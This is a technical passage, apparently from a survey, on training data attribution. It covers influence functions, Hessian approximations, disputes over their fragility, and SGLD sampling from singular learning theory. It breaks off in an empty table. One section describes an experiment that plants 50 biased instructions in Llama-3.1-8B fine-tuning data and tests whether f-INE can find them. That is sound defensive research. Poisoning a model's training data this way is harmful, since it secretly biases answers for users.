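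The derivative of this response is −(G + γI)⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, where G is the Gauss-Newton approximation of the Hessian. The loss depends on the weights through the network's output, so its curvature comes from both the curvature of the loss as a function of the output and the curvature of the output as a function of the weights. Gauss-Newton keeps only the first, which amounts to treating the network as linear in its weights near w*.

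For example, let a network with one weight have the output w² and the loss ½(w² − 1)². At w = 0.5, the true second derivative is −0.5, but the Gauss-Newton value is 1. At w = 1, where the output fits the target exactly, both are 4. The Gauss-Newton matrix G never has negative eigenvalues, so any positive damping makes it invertible. Omitting the rest of the curvature doesn't necessarily make the scores worse. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, scores from the Gauss-Newton version matched further training better than scores from the true Hessian.

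The modified problem makes the formula well defined, but the formula then measures only how the model would adjust to one text while its other outputs stay nearly the same. Grosse and colleagues expect this measure to miss important events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits. They check how well their estimates match the response function, but leave open how well the response function matches what happens in training.

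### Solving for the inverse step by step

The influence formula requires only the product of the inverse Hessian and a vector, not the full inverse, which would be too large to store. The usual procedure computes H⁻¹∇φ once per query, then takes its dot product with each training example's gradient. Software can multiply the Hessian itself by a vector without forming the matrix, in about the time it takes to compute a gradient.

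Conjugate gradient, one of two methods Koh and Liang used, computes H⁻¹v without inverting H. It uses repeated Hessian-vector products to search for the vector t that minimizes ½tᵀHt − vᵀt, which is H⁻¹v. An exact answer takes as many steps as there are weights, but far fewer usually give a good approximation. Each step goes through the whole dataset, and the method works poorly with small random batches.

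LiSSA (the linear time stochastic second-order algorithm) does work with batches. To compute (G + γI)⁻¹v, it starts with r = v and repeats

r ← v + (I − α(G + γI)) r,

with a fresh batch estimate of G each time. After enough repetitions, αr is close to the answer. The step size α must be small enough for the steepest direction.

Suppose the curvature is 3 in one direction and 0.01 in another, with α = 0.1 and no damping, so the correct answers are 1/3 and 100. LiSSA reaches 0.327 in the steep direction after ten repetitions, but only 63 in the flat direction after a thousand. Stopping early therefore acts as extra damping on the flat directions, even if unintended. The formula for this partial sum is nearly the same as SOURCE's formula for a segment of training.

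The batches make the result noisy, so Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 repetitions each. LiSSA must repeat the whole procedure for each new query.

### EK-FAC

EK-FAC replaces the repeated steps with a simplified matrix that is easy to invert. One fits it once per model, and it then serves every query. The name stands for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. Grosse and colleagues build it as follows:

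1. Ignore all interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own separate block of G.
2. Within a layer, use the fact that a weight's gradient on one token is the product of two numbers, the input that the weight multiplies and the gradient at the output it feeds. An entry of G is the average of a product of two such gradients. Assume that inputs and output gradients are independent, and replace this average with the product of two separate averages.
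3. Find the eigenvectors of the two small matrices that result. Combined, they give a set of directions for the whole layer.
4. Measure the average squared gradient along each of these directions, using the actual gradients summed over the tokens of a text. This is the eigenvalue correction, and it repairs some of the damage from step 2.
5. To apply the inverse to a vector, express it in these directions, divide each entry by its measured value plus γ, and convert back.

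For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full block would have 16 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 17 million in total. The gradients for the fit come from tokens sampled from the model's predictions rather than the real next tokens, because their average then equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. Grosse and colleagues set the damping in each layer to a tenth of its average eigenvalue.

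Kreer and colleagues emphasize that this approximation leaves an error however much data one uses for the fit, since the true G doesn't have the simple structure it assumes. EK-FAC also handles only certain types of layer. Grosse and colleagues apply it to the MLP weights and treat attention as fixed. They justify this by noting that MLPs hold most of a transformer's weights and that earlier work located factual knowledge there, but they acknowledge that they probably miss some influence.

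Ignoring interactions between layers makes the total influence a sum with one term per layer, so one can see in which layers a training text affects the query. In the language models that Grosse and colleagues studied, influence was spread fairly evenly over the layers on average. The top and bottom layers mostly linked texts with similar wording, and the middle layers linked texts with related themes. This is some evidence about internal structure, though it depends on an approximation that rules out joint effects between layers.

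A similar sum runs over the tokens of the training text, but it is harder to interpret because the gradient at one token also carries information from the tokens before and after it.

### Compressed gradients and simpler matrices

TRAK makes the Gauss-Newton matrix small enough to invert directly. It multiplies the gradient of each example's output by the same random matrix, which gives a much shorter vector, and builds the Gauss-Newton matrix from these vectors. The full method averages over many separately trained models, but only one is available when the model is fixed. Wei and colleagues tested this single-model version without damping and found that it approximated further training poorly.

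DataInf starts from an average of simple matrices, one per training example, plus damping. Inverting that average is hard, but each example's damped matrix has a closed-form inverse, so DataInf inverts each matrix first and then averages the inverses. This gives a different result from inverting the average. For example, the average of 1 and 3 is 2, whose inverse is 0.5, but the average of their inverses is about 0.67.

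The swap loses much of the curvature information. The inverse for a single example differs from division by γ in only one direction, so the average of these inverses is also close to division by γ unless many gradients point in similar directions. This would explain why Wei and colleagues found DataInf's scores almost identical to plain gradient products, with a cosine similarity typically above 0.95.

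The simplest version, the gradient product, replaces H with the identity matrix. This gives −∇φ(w*)·∇ℓᵢ(w*), which is TracIn with only the final checkpoint, up to sign and a constant factor. In the two-weight model, it gives the new example an influence of 1 on both u + v and u, because it doesn't account for how the old data constrain u + v. Very strong damping has the same effect as dropping the Hessian, so increasing γ gradually changes the full influence function into the gradient product.

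Researchers disagree about how much is lost by using gradient products alone. When Grosse and colleagues used them to rank texts for a large language model, the top texts had no noticeable relationship to the query, whereas the top texts ranked with EK-FAC were clearly related to it. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled comparison of three choices of Hessian, suggests that the gradient product may be a better choice than it seems.

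### Better approximations since 2025

It isn't obvious that a more faithful Hessian gives better scores. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) points out that influence estimates might tolerate some errors in the curvature and be very sensitive to others.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, found that computing these products more accurately substantially improves attribution. Their algorithm, ASTRA, combines EK-FAC with the repeated steps of LiSSA. It starts from EK-FAC's answer, then repeatedly uses batches of data to measure how far the current answer is from solving the exact equation and corrects it. It also uses EK-FAC to rescale each correction, so that it takes larger steps in flat directions.

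In the earlier example, suppose EK-FAC estimates the flat direction's curvature as 0.008 instead of 0.01. The first guess for the inverse is then 125 instead of 100. One correction gives 93.75 and the next 101.6, whereas LiSSA was still at 63 after a thousand steps. ASTRA converges more slowly on real networks, taking hundreds of steps where LiSSA may take thousands.

ASTRA's influence scores reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many of the tests by Wang and colleagues. Averaging the scores from several trained models often raised this to 0.6. For a convolutional network, a type on which EK-FAC does badly, the averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Someone with a single fixed model can't get all of these gains, because averaging requires more training runs.

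Wang and colleagues also separated the directions by curvature and found that those with low curvature are essential for good scores. This helps explain why LiSSA is hard to tune, because stopping it early suppresses these directions.

Other recent work aims to compute the inverse with fewer resources without making the scores worse. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) builds on LoGRA, which compresses each layer's gradients with two small random matrices. LoRIF stores the compressed gradients in an even simpler form, keeps only the r directions in which the gradients vary most, and sets the curvature to γ in all other directions. It used 2.3 to 20 times less storage than LoGRA and answered queries 1.3 to 20 times faster, with equal or better scores.

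With r = 0, LoRIF reduces to the gradient product. Flat directions still have a large effect, because the method divides them by a small γ, but it no longer distinguishes between them. This did little harm on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, where only a small fraction of the directions gave an LDS close to that of the full matrix.

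## How close gradient estimates come to actual training

Someone who has only the final weights can't test an influence score by retraining, but can test it by further training, which Wei and colleagues propose as the reference for methods that work on a fixed model. They define the score of example i as

aᵢ = average over ξ of [φ(w₋ᵢ(ξ)) − φ(w_all(ξ))].

Here φ is the query's loss, and ξ is the random order of the training examples. Two copies of the model start from w*. One trains on all the data and reaches w_all(ξ), while the other trains without example i and reaches w₋ᵢ(ξ). A positive score means that leaving the example out raises the query's loss, so the example helps.

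Comparing two copies, rather than one copy with the original model, removes the effect of training for longer. The three-point model from earlier, stopped at w = 1.53, has a loss of 0.110 on the point 2. One more step on all three points lowers that loss to less than 0.001, while one more step without the point 6 leaves it almost unchanged, at 0.113. The loss is therefore 0.113 higher without 6, so 6 helps. Comparing the copy trained without 6 to the original model would miss this effect, because their losses are almost the same.

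The score also depends on how long the two copies train. It is slightly negative after three steps and reaches −0.375 when both copies have converged, the same score that retraining gives. Wei and colleagues do not settle how long the further training should be. The effect may be too small to measure after too little training, and too much may produce a result that is no longer specific to the model being studied.

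### Deriving the gradient formulas

Suppose further training moves the weights only a short distance Δ. Apart from a constant, its objective is then approximately

∇L(w*)·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ + (γ/2)‖Δ‖²,

where the last term is the damping penalty.

The first-order version drops the Hessian term. With all the data, the minimum is at Δ = −∇L/γ. Without example i, the total gradient is ∇L − ∇ℓᵢ, and the minimum is at −(∇L − ∇ℓᵢ)/γ. The two endpoints differ by ∇ℓᵢ/γ. The total gradient ∇L has cancelled, so the formula doesn't require a converged model. Multiplying by the query's gradient gives

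aᵢ ≈ ∇φ·∇ℓᵢ / γ,

which is the gradient product.

The second-order version keeps the Hessian term, and the same steps lead to

aᵢ ≈ ∇φᵀ(H + γI)⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

This is the damped influence function, with the sign reversed because it describes removing the example. It ignores the small change in H from removing example i. Including that change gives the correction term for unconverged models.

Over K steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate α, the two copies drift apart by about αK∇ℓᵢ, as long as the gradients hardly change. So 1/γ corresponds to training time, and the derivation suggests that the gradient product should fit short runs. Over longer runs, the curvature limits the drift in steep directions, so the influence function should do better.

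### Eight methods against further training

Wei and colleagues tested this on six datasets:

| Data | Model | Examples left out | Longest further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete Strength and Energy Efficiency (regression) | Small network with two hidden layers | 100 | 500 passes through the data |
| FICO Challenge (classification) | Same | 100 | 200 passes |
| Folktables (whether a person earns over $50,000) | Same | 100 | 25 passes |
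| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | ResNet-9, a convolutional network | 50 | 10 passes |
| SST-2 (whether a text is positive or negative) | BERT, an older language model | 50 | 1 pass |

They picked the left-out examples at random, removed them one at a time, and averaged each result over 100 random data orders. The learning rate was a tenth of the original. To leave out an example, they subtracted its loss, divided by the number of training examples, from the loss of every batch, so the result didn't depend on which batch the example would have been in.

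On some datasets, adjusting for longer training by subtracting the result of training on all the data left an offset that was the same for every example but varied from one pass to the next. In their main results, Wei and colleagues therefore subtracted the average over all the leave-one-out runs instead.

For each query, they measured the cosine similarity between a method's list of scores and the list from further training. This is the dot product of the two lists after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 if one list is a positive multiple of the other and 0 if they are orthogonal. Unlike correlation, it penalizes a method whose scores are all too high by the same amount.

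The gradient product started with some of the highest similarities of any method, then declined with further training. Influence functions computed with conjugate gradient or LiSSA held steady or improved but never reached the gradient product's best values, though conjugate gradient overtook the gradient product late in the run on Folktables. DataInf behaved like the gradient product throughout, usually with slightly higher similarity. EK-FAC did at least as well as LiSSA on Folktables, CIFAR-10 and SST-2, but worse on the three smaller tabular datasets.

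That pattern fits the derivation, but the influence functions' low similarity is surprising because they use more information. The damping may be part of the reason. Wei and colleagues set it to 0.01 and noticed that similarity kept rising as they increased it. Stronger damping moves an influence function toward the gradient product, so this is more evidence that the curvature correction wasn't helping much over runs of this length.

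Agreement was much worse on the photographs and texts for every method. On SST-2, almost all of the 50 reference scores were close to zero, and one or two were large. The same two training phrases, "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" and "a fresh infusion", had the most influence on nearly every test sentence. The cosine similarity therefore depends mostly on whether a method scores those two phrases correctly.

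The reference scores from further training do at least identify mislabeled examples better than chance. Wei and colleagues flipped the labels of 20% of the left-out examples and measured how often the scores ranked a flipped example as more suspicious than an unflipped one. This happened 99.5% of the time on SST-2, 76% on FICO and 63% on Folktables, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The fragility dispute

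Doubts about influence functions in neural networks predate this experiment. Koh and Liang got good results on a convolutional network with about 2,600 weights. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested whether those results carried over to larger networks.

The first experiment used a network small enough that its Hessian could be computed exactly, trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements. Predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.97 when training included weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 when it didn't. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Since the Hessian was exact, errors in approximating its inverse can't explain these drops.

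On MNIST's handwritten digits, with weight decay and the highest-loss test image, the correlation was 0.95 for Koh and Liang's small network but only 0.24 for the much deeper ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.46 for ResNet-50 and above 0.6 for most of the other networks. Three of them had higher correlations without weight decay, so the improvement from weight decay on Iris isn't a general rule.

These correlations cover only the 40 training images with the highest influence scores. On the small MNIST network, Basu and colleagues also tested images around the 30th percentile, where the agreement fell sharply.

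Basu and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs. For each of two test photographs, they removed the 50 most influential training photographs one at a time and trained the model for two extra passes after each removal. The correlations between the estimated and actual changes in loss were below 0.15. In a control run with the same two extra passes on all the data, the loss on one of the test photographs fell by 0.679. A shift shared by all 50 runs wouldn't lower a correlation, but the runs also varied a great deal, and removing one photograph in 1.2 million probably has a much smaller effect than that variation. They doubted that leave-one-out tests are reliable at this scale and suggested removing groups instead.

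This work compared gradient estimates with further training, for about 6% of the original steps on MNIST and CIFAR-10, without averaging over seeds. People often take it as evidence about retraining from scratch. Basu and colleagues compared further training with retraining from scratch and got similar correlations from both.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that influence functions give accurate answers to a different question. They divided the mismatch with leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

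1. Retraining starts from random weights, and influence functions describe a change around w*.
2. Damping holds the weights near w*, and ordinary training doesn't.
3. Retraining an unconverged model may change it mostly by fitting the other examples better.
4. The formula extrapolates along a straight line.
5. The computation of the inverse is inexact.

They regard only the last two as errors. The first three are differences between questions, and the proximal objective, which defines the proximal Bregman response function, builds all three into the reference:

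minimize D₁(w) + … + Dₙ(w) − εℓᵢ(w) + (γ/2)‖w − w*‖².

Here ε is the weight taken away from example i, and D is the Bregman divergence, the penalty for moving an output y away from its current value y*:

D = ℓ(y) − ℓ(y*) − ∇ℓ(y*)·(y − y*).

For the usual losses, this amounts to training on the model's own current predictions instead of the true labels.

For example, suppose the point 6 loses 1% of its weight in the three-point model stopped at w = 1.53. The influence function without damping predicts that w will fall by 0.0149, and solving the proximal problem gives almost the same fall, 0.01495. But if the model is trained to convergence with and without this change, the endpoints differ by only 0.0100. This is because the proximal problem keeps the pull of the point 6 at its present strength, while in real training that pull would weaken as w approached 3.

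Bae and colleagues trained networks on a tenth of MNIST and removed 20 random examples from the training data, one at a time. The table gives the correlation between the influence function's predictions and the change in test loss under each reference.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training | Proximal objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
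| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The results in the last column are impressive, but less so by rank. LeNet's correlation drops from 0.93 to 0.52, which suggests that a few examples with large effects account for much of the higher figure. The results in the middle column are far below what Basu and colleagues found for similar networks. The choice of examples probably explains a lot of this gap, because Basu and colleagues tested the examples with the highest scores, while random examples usually have tiny effects that noise can hide.

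The first three parts of the mismatch were also the largest in a two-layer transformer language model trained on newspaper text, where the lack of convergence contributed the most. For most of the networks, the two real errors were at least ten times smaller than the other parts. The straight-line error rose sharply as more examples were removed at once, and it shrank in wider networks. The effect of width seems to conflict with the Iris finding, but Basu and colleagues measured the total mismatch rather than the straight-line error alone.

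Neither paper settled the question. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues considered the cause of the fragility still unclear and re-examined the metrics and procedures used in the experiments. Wei and colleagues object that the proximal objective is nonstandard and was chosen to be close to influence functions, whereas further training uses the ordinary loss. They also cite a 2023 paper by Schioppa and others, which found that influence functions and TracIn lose predictive power as training continues and the weights of the two copies diverge.

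The proximal objective has nevertheless become a common way to define what the formula computes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents it as a classical remedy for the unrealistic assumptions of the original derivation. *Steering by Influence* (2026) treats the damped Gauss-Newton formula as the exact influence for this objective. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates estimates for groups of examples against the proximal response rather than the response of the real training objective. The proximal objective is a sensible target for checking the mathematics and the code, but a method can match it perfectly and still predict real training badly, as in the three-point model.

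### Tests on language models

Grosse and colleagues' estimates for language models with up to 52 billion weights have the same limitation, because they also approximate the proximal response. The top-ranked texts were related to the query, but a text can resemble a query without affecting the model's answer.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings across several tasks. They blame errors in the inverse Hessian for models this large, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and a weak connection between changes in the weights and changes in behavior. The third cause would be the most serious, because a more accurate inverse wouldn't fix it and it would also affect other methods that infer a change in behavior from a small change in the weights.

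MAGIC predicted almost perfectly how small changes to the data would affect the fine-tuned Gemma-2B's behavior, at least when the random seed was fixed. This counts against the third cause as a general explanation.

### Influence as a hypothesis test

In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) start from the problem that influence scores can depend on the random seed. In one example, they trained a small network on MNIST and swapped the order of two images of the digit 1. An image got a high influence score when it came first and a much lower one when it came second.

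Averaging over seeds can hide differences that matter when choosing which example to remove. If removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of the runs and otherwise does nothing, their average effects are equal. But someone who plans a single run should remove the first example, while someone who will do many runs and keep the best should remove the second.

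Panda and colleagues define influence by how easily one could tell from the results whether an example, or a group of examples, was in the training data. Imagine many runs with it and many without. An observer sees the query's loss from one run and has to guess which kind of run it was. If p is the rate of false alarms and q the rate of misses, the influence is

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − p) − Φ⁻¹(q),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If the observer is wrong 16% of the time in each direction, μ is about 2, and if the observer can only guess, μ is 0. A single number is normally too little to describe the trade-off between the two kinds of error. But training consists of many similar steps, and Panda and colleagues prove that in such a case the trade-off approaches the one for two normal curves, which μ describes completely.

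Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs. Panda and colleagues' algorithm, f-INE, instead records two sets of gradient products throughout one run. One set is between the query and a random batch that includes the example, and the other is between the query and a batch that doesn't. The algorithm trains a second model alongside and subtracts its values to remove trends common to both models. It then tries every threshold for separating the two sets and keeps the μ of largest magnitude. The authors acknowledge that values from one run aren't fully independent, so it isn't clear that they can replace values from separate runs.

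The researchers tested f-INE on Llama-3.1-8B. They added 50 instructions with answers biased against Joe Biden to a clean fine-tuning set, and in a separate case added 50 about abortion. Negative answers to ten test questions rose by 40% in the Biden case and 60% in the abortion case. For Biden, the top 20% of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of the biased instructions. The top 20% contained 44% with LESS, which averages gradient similarities over checkpoints, and would contain 20% with a random ranking.

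One biased instruction, a story about Biden's childhood, scored 2.64 with f-INE and 0.04 with LESS. The average similarity between its gradients and the query was about the same as for other data, but this average doesn't show that the similarity was far higher at a few checkpoints.

The f-INE scores also varied less across three training runs. Over the full dataset, their variation relative to their average size was 64% lower than that of the LESS scores. This measure somewhat favors f-INE, because scores that average close to zero look unstable even if they barely change.

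f-INE requires checkpoints, 100 of them in the main experiments, so it doesn't work on a model for which only the final weights exist. Finding planted instructions is also easier than predicting what would happen without them, because a method can find them by their resemblance to the test questions.

### Estimate, reference or question

Noise in the training runs used as the reference explains some of the failures. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, averaging over more seeds improved agreement on every dataset, though most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20. Agreement on photographs and texts was still poor with 100 seeds, and further averaging would probably not have fixed that. The ImageNet experiment, however, used single runs and removed only one photograph out of 1.2 million, so its result is very little evidence about influence functions.

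At least in small networks, gradient estimates fail to predict retraining mostly because they are better suited to predicting the effects of further training. Wei and colleagues found almost no match between such estimates and retraining on the Concrete Strength and Energy Efficiency datasets, but on the same datasets, the same kinds of scores agreed far better with further training.

For the photographs and texts, the formulas approximated further training badly, even though that is what they are meant to approximate. The error probably lies in the estimate, because even a short real run can move the weights outside the region where a linear or quadratic approximation holds. Wang and colleagues' work on ASTRA also supports this explanation, since a more accurate inverse improved the LDS without any change in the reference. An estimate can match the proximal response and still have this problem,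 because the proximal response doesn't involve the real training loss.

For large language models, it is hard to say how much each explanation contributes. The most informative test would be to train the model further on a fixed set of texts and average the results over seeds, but this takes a lot of compute. For BERT, Wei and colleagues needed 5,000 runs of 12 minutes each, about 1,000 GPU-hours for 50 examples. Using ten seeds instead of 100 would reduce that to 100 GPU-hours, and they suggest using LoRA to reduce the compute per run. Olmo 3 32B has roughly 300 times as many weights as BERT, so each run would take more compute.

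## Sampling weights near the trained ones

Sampling methods avoid inverting the Hessian by recording the losses at many weight settings around w*. They also address a more basic problem, that the exact position of w* is partly an accident of training.

### Many weights for one function

Consider a network with one hidden unit, whose output for an input x is v × max(0, ux). The weights u = 2, v = 3 and the weights u = 1, v = 6 give the same function, because only the product uv matters when u is positive. For two positive inputs, however, the dot product of their loss gradients is proportional to u² + v², which is 13 for the first pair of weights and 37 for the second. An attribution score based on gradient products would almost triple, although the model behaves identically. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, mention this kind of rescaling as a reason the size of a single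 weight or gradient isn't always meaningful.

Singular learning theory, set out in Sumio Watanabe's 2009 book, therefore studies the whole set of weights whose loss lies within a small amount ε of the minimum. Its central question is how fast the set's volume shrinks as ε does. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) explains the contrast with classical statistics. In a regular model, different weights always give different predictions and the loss curves upward in every direction around the minimum, so with d weights the volume shrinks like ε^(d/2). In a singular model it shrinks more slowly, like ε^λ with λ below d/2, apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient.

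For two weights with the loss u² + v², the set with loss below ε is a disc, and making ε 100 times smaller makes its area 100 times smaller. For the loss (u + v)², the set is a strip along the flat direction, and its area becomes only 10 times smaller. Curvature alone doesn't determine how fast the set shrinks. The loss u⁴ has zero second derivative at its minimum, so its Hessian there is the same as that of a completely flat loss, but the data still constrain u, and the width of the low-loss set shrinks like ε^(1/4).

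Watanabe's theory concerns Bayesian learning, in which the data determine a probability distribution over weights. If two regions fit n examples equally well and one has a λ lower by 1/2, that region has about √n times as much probability, apart from constant factors. With 10,000 examples, that is 100 times as much. Ordinary training follows gradients and doesn't sample from this distribution, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no complete theory connecting the two. The theory is a good reason to study the region around w*, but it doesn't prove that training is more likely to end in large regions.

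### The local posterior

Averaging over the low-loss set directly is impractical because it has as many dimensions as the model has weights. The set may also include distant solutions unrelated to the trained model. Adam and colleagues use two steps to turn the set into something they can sample.

They begin by replacing the hard limit on the loss with the factor exp(−βL(w)), where L is the total loss on the training data. No weight setting is forbidden, but one whose total loss is higher by 1/β is only 37% as probable. The inverse temperature β thus does the work of 1/ε. They then multiply by a Gaussian factor centered on w*, which makes distant settings improbable even if their loss is low. The result is the local posterior:

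p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The second term is the same quadratic penalty as the damping in influence functions. Many papers write the first term as nβ times the average loss, and Kreer and colleagues treat nβ as a single setting.

Where the loss is quadratic with curvature σ, the standard deviation of the draws is 1/√(βσ + γ). The table shows this standard deviation for a direction with curvature 4 and for a flat direction.

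| β | γ | Spread where the curvature is 4 | Spread in a flat direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.098 | 0.1 |

Raising β narrows the spread of the draws only in the direction that the data constrain, which makes the shape of the loss more visible. Kreer and colleagues compare β to the resolution of the measurement. Raising γ narrows the spread in every direction. When γ is much larger than βσ, the spread is almost the same in every direction, so the draws barely depend on the data.

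The one-unit network illustrates this drawback. Suppose its only training example has x = 1 and target 6, with half the squared error as its loss. With β = 1,000 and γ = 100, the output for x = 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.032 across the draws, whether w* is u = 2, v = 3 or u = 1, v = 6, so the spread barely depends on how the product uv is split between the two weights. With β = 1 and γ = 1,000, the standard deviations are 0.11 and 0.19 respectively, so the split matters again. How much a local posterior depends on the particular weights in w* is therefore determined by the balance between β and γ.

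### The SGLD algorithm

Nobody can draw from this distribution directly in a large network, so researchers use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. Each update has the form

w ← w − (η/2)[β(n/m) Σₖ ∇ℓₖ(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √η ξ,

where the sum runs over a minibatch of m examples and ξ is a list of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution. Kreer and colleagues use it as follows:

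1. Start a chain at w*.
2. Compute and store the loss on every training text and every query under study. This requires running the model but no gradients.
3. Draw a random minibatch of training examples. Add up their gradients and multiply by n/m, which estimates the gradient of the total loss, then multiply by β.
4. Add the pull toward w*, which is γ times the current displacement.
5. Move the weights against the result, by η/2 times its size.
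6. Add random noise with variance η to every weight.
7. Return to step 2 until the chain has produced enough draws. Some runs discard the earliest ones as burn-in, because the chain is still close to its starting point.
8. Run several chains from w* with different random numbers, pool their draws, and compute the covariances between the stored losses.

Suppose the three-point model, trained to w* = 3, has moved to w = 3.2 in a chain with β = γ = 1 and η = 0.1. The full gradient is 0.6 and the pull is 0.2, so the weight should move by −0.04 before the noise is added. But if the minibatch contains a single point, the move is −0.34 for the point 1, −0.19 for the point 2 and +0.41 for the point 6. These moves average −0.04, but their variation adds randomness that the formula for the local posterior doesn't include. The deliberate noise has a standard deviation of 0.32.

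Apart from the noise and the pull toward w*, SGLD is ordinary minibatch training, and a chain can improve the model on its batch. But training is meant to settle at a low loss, while the noise in SGLD keeps the weights moving so that the draws sample the region around w*. No example is left out, and the same chains are used for every pair of texts. Because each chain starts from w*, the result measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

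### Convergence and the choice of settings

SGLD approximates a continuous-time process with exact gradients, whose long-run distribution is the local posterior. Real chains take finite steps, use noisy gradients and stop early. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, find that the theorems guaranteeing convergence despite these differences assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows away from the minimum. Many singular models exceed that limit.

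The loss w⁴, for example, has the gradient 4w³. With ηβ = 0.01, and ignoring the noise and the pull, one step from w = 5 leads to 2.5. From w = 12, a step overshoots the minimum at 0 and lands at −22.6, and the next step leads to 207. A chain that moves more than 10 away from the minimum never returns. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, is a polynomial of degree twice the number of layers, so the usual conditions fail for networks with two or more layers.

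These theorems concern exploring the whole loss surface, but attribution only requires sampling near w*. Samplers often seem to work there, though Hitchcock and Hoogland say that why they work is an open problem.

Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that there is also no rigorous way to choose β and γ. Both are part of the definition of the local posterior, so changing them changes what one measures, not just how accurately one measures it. The step size η should in theory affect only how well the chain approximates its target, but a large step widens the distribution of the draws and a small one requires a longer chain. In retraining tests on an image network, Kreer and colleagues found that their LDS was stable over a wide range of settings, which is reassuring for a user who needs only a ranking.

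### Tests against known values

Hitchcock and Hoogland built a benchmark from deep linear networks, because mathematicians have worked out the exact learning coefficient for them. A sampler's estimate of it is

λ̂ = β × (average total loss over the draws − total loss at w*).

If the draws follow the local posterior and the pull is weak, each fully constrained direction adds 1/2 to this estimate, and each flat direction adds nothing.

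They tested five samplers on networks with roughly 100,000 to 100 million weights. Every sampler was right on average at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD was close to the truth, a substantial fraction of its runs diverged. RMSProp-SGLD, which adjusts each weight's step and noise to the recent size of its gradients, worked best. It was accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and its estimates were obviously wrong when the step was too large. On attention heads of a small language model, where the true values are unknown, plain SGLD could give plausible but wrong estimates without warning.

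This is the best evidence that short chains can measure something real about the region around w*, but it is limited. Deep linear networks are only one kind of singular model, and knowing the correct answer lets researchers recognize a good step size. The learning coefficient also summarizes the total loss in one number, so a sampler could estimate it correctly and still misjudge how the losses on two particular texts vary together.

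Cullen and colleagues provide weaker support from small networks that square the output of each hidden unit. For a network that adds numbers modulo p using K hidden units, their theory predicts λ = K(3p − 1)/2, and their sampled estimates rise linearly with K and p. But the network has 3pK weights, so an estimate that merely tracked the number of weights would also rise linearly.

Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, corrects a different error, the extra variance that minibatches add to another estimate of λ. This estimate is β² times the variance of the total loss over the draws, and it doesn't require knowing the loss at the minimum. To save computation, people usually evaluate the loss on a random minibatch at each draw, so it would vary even if the weights didn't change. Cai evaluates the same weights on several independent batches,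 measures how much the results differ, and subtracts the corresponding variance.

In a test with the loss u², the correct value for that step size was 0.55, while the uncorrected estimate was 6.8 and the corrected one was 0.58. Cai also followed five small networks as they learned to recognize handwritten digits. After 40 passes through the data, batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. Between passes 40 and 100, the uncorrected variance fell on average from 801 to 559 while the corrected variance rose from 180 to 228, so the noise had hidden an increase.

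The correction doesn't help if the draws themselves are biased. Cai also shows that a loss with a constant slope and no curvature produces a variance that depends on the strength of the pull, which makes estimates hard to interpret when a model hasn't converged. Kreer and colleagues evaluate the same complete texts at every draw, so batch noise of this kind is not a problem for the covariances they compute.

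### How far the draws move in Pythia-1B

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) measured how far the draws travel in a language model of realistic size, which none of the tests above did. They gave Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights, strings of nested brackets and scored it wherever the next token was a closing bracket.

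The experiment covered four attention heads, one MLP block and the full model, each at four stages of training. Each combination had two chains, for a total of 48. The settings came from a reference implementation of the method, with γ = 100, minibatches of eight strings and 160 updates per chain. We set nβ to 636 using the usual rule n/log n, where n is the number of scored positions, 5,475. Ji and colleagues also tried nβ = 1,700.

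A draw counted as local only if it passed several checks. Most importantly, the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence had to stay below 0.02. This divergence is zero if two models predict identical probabilities and grows as their predictions differ. The loss could change by at most 0.1 and the accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, and no weight matrix could move by more than half the typical size of its entries (their root mean square).

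| Settings | Median displacement, in typical weight sizes | Chains that ended within the limits | Median KL divergence | Loss of the full model (1.38 before sampling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
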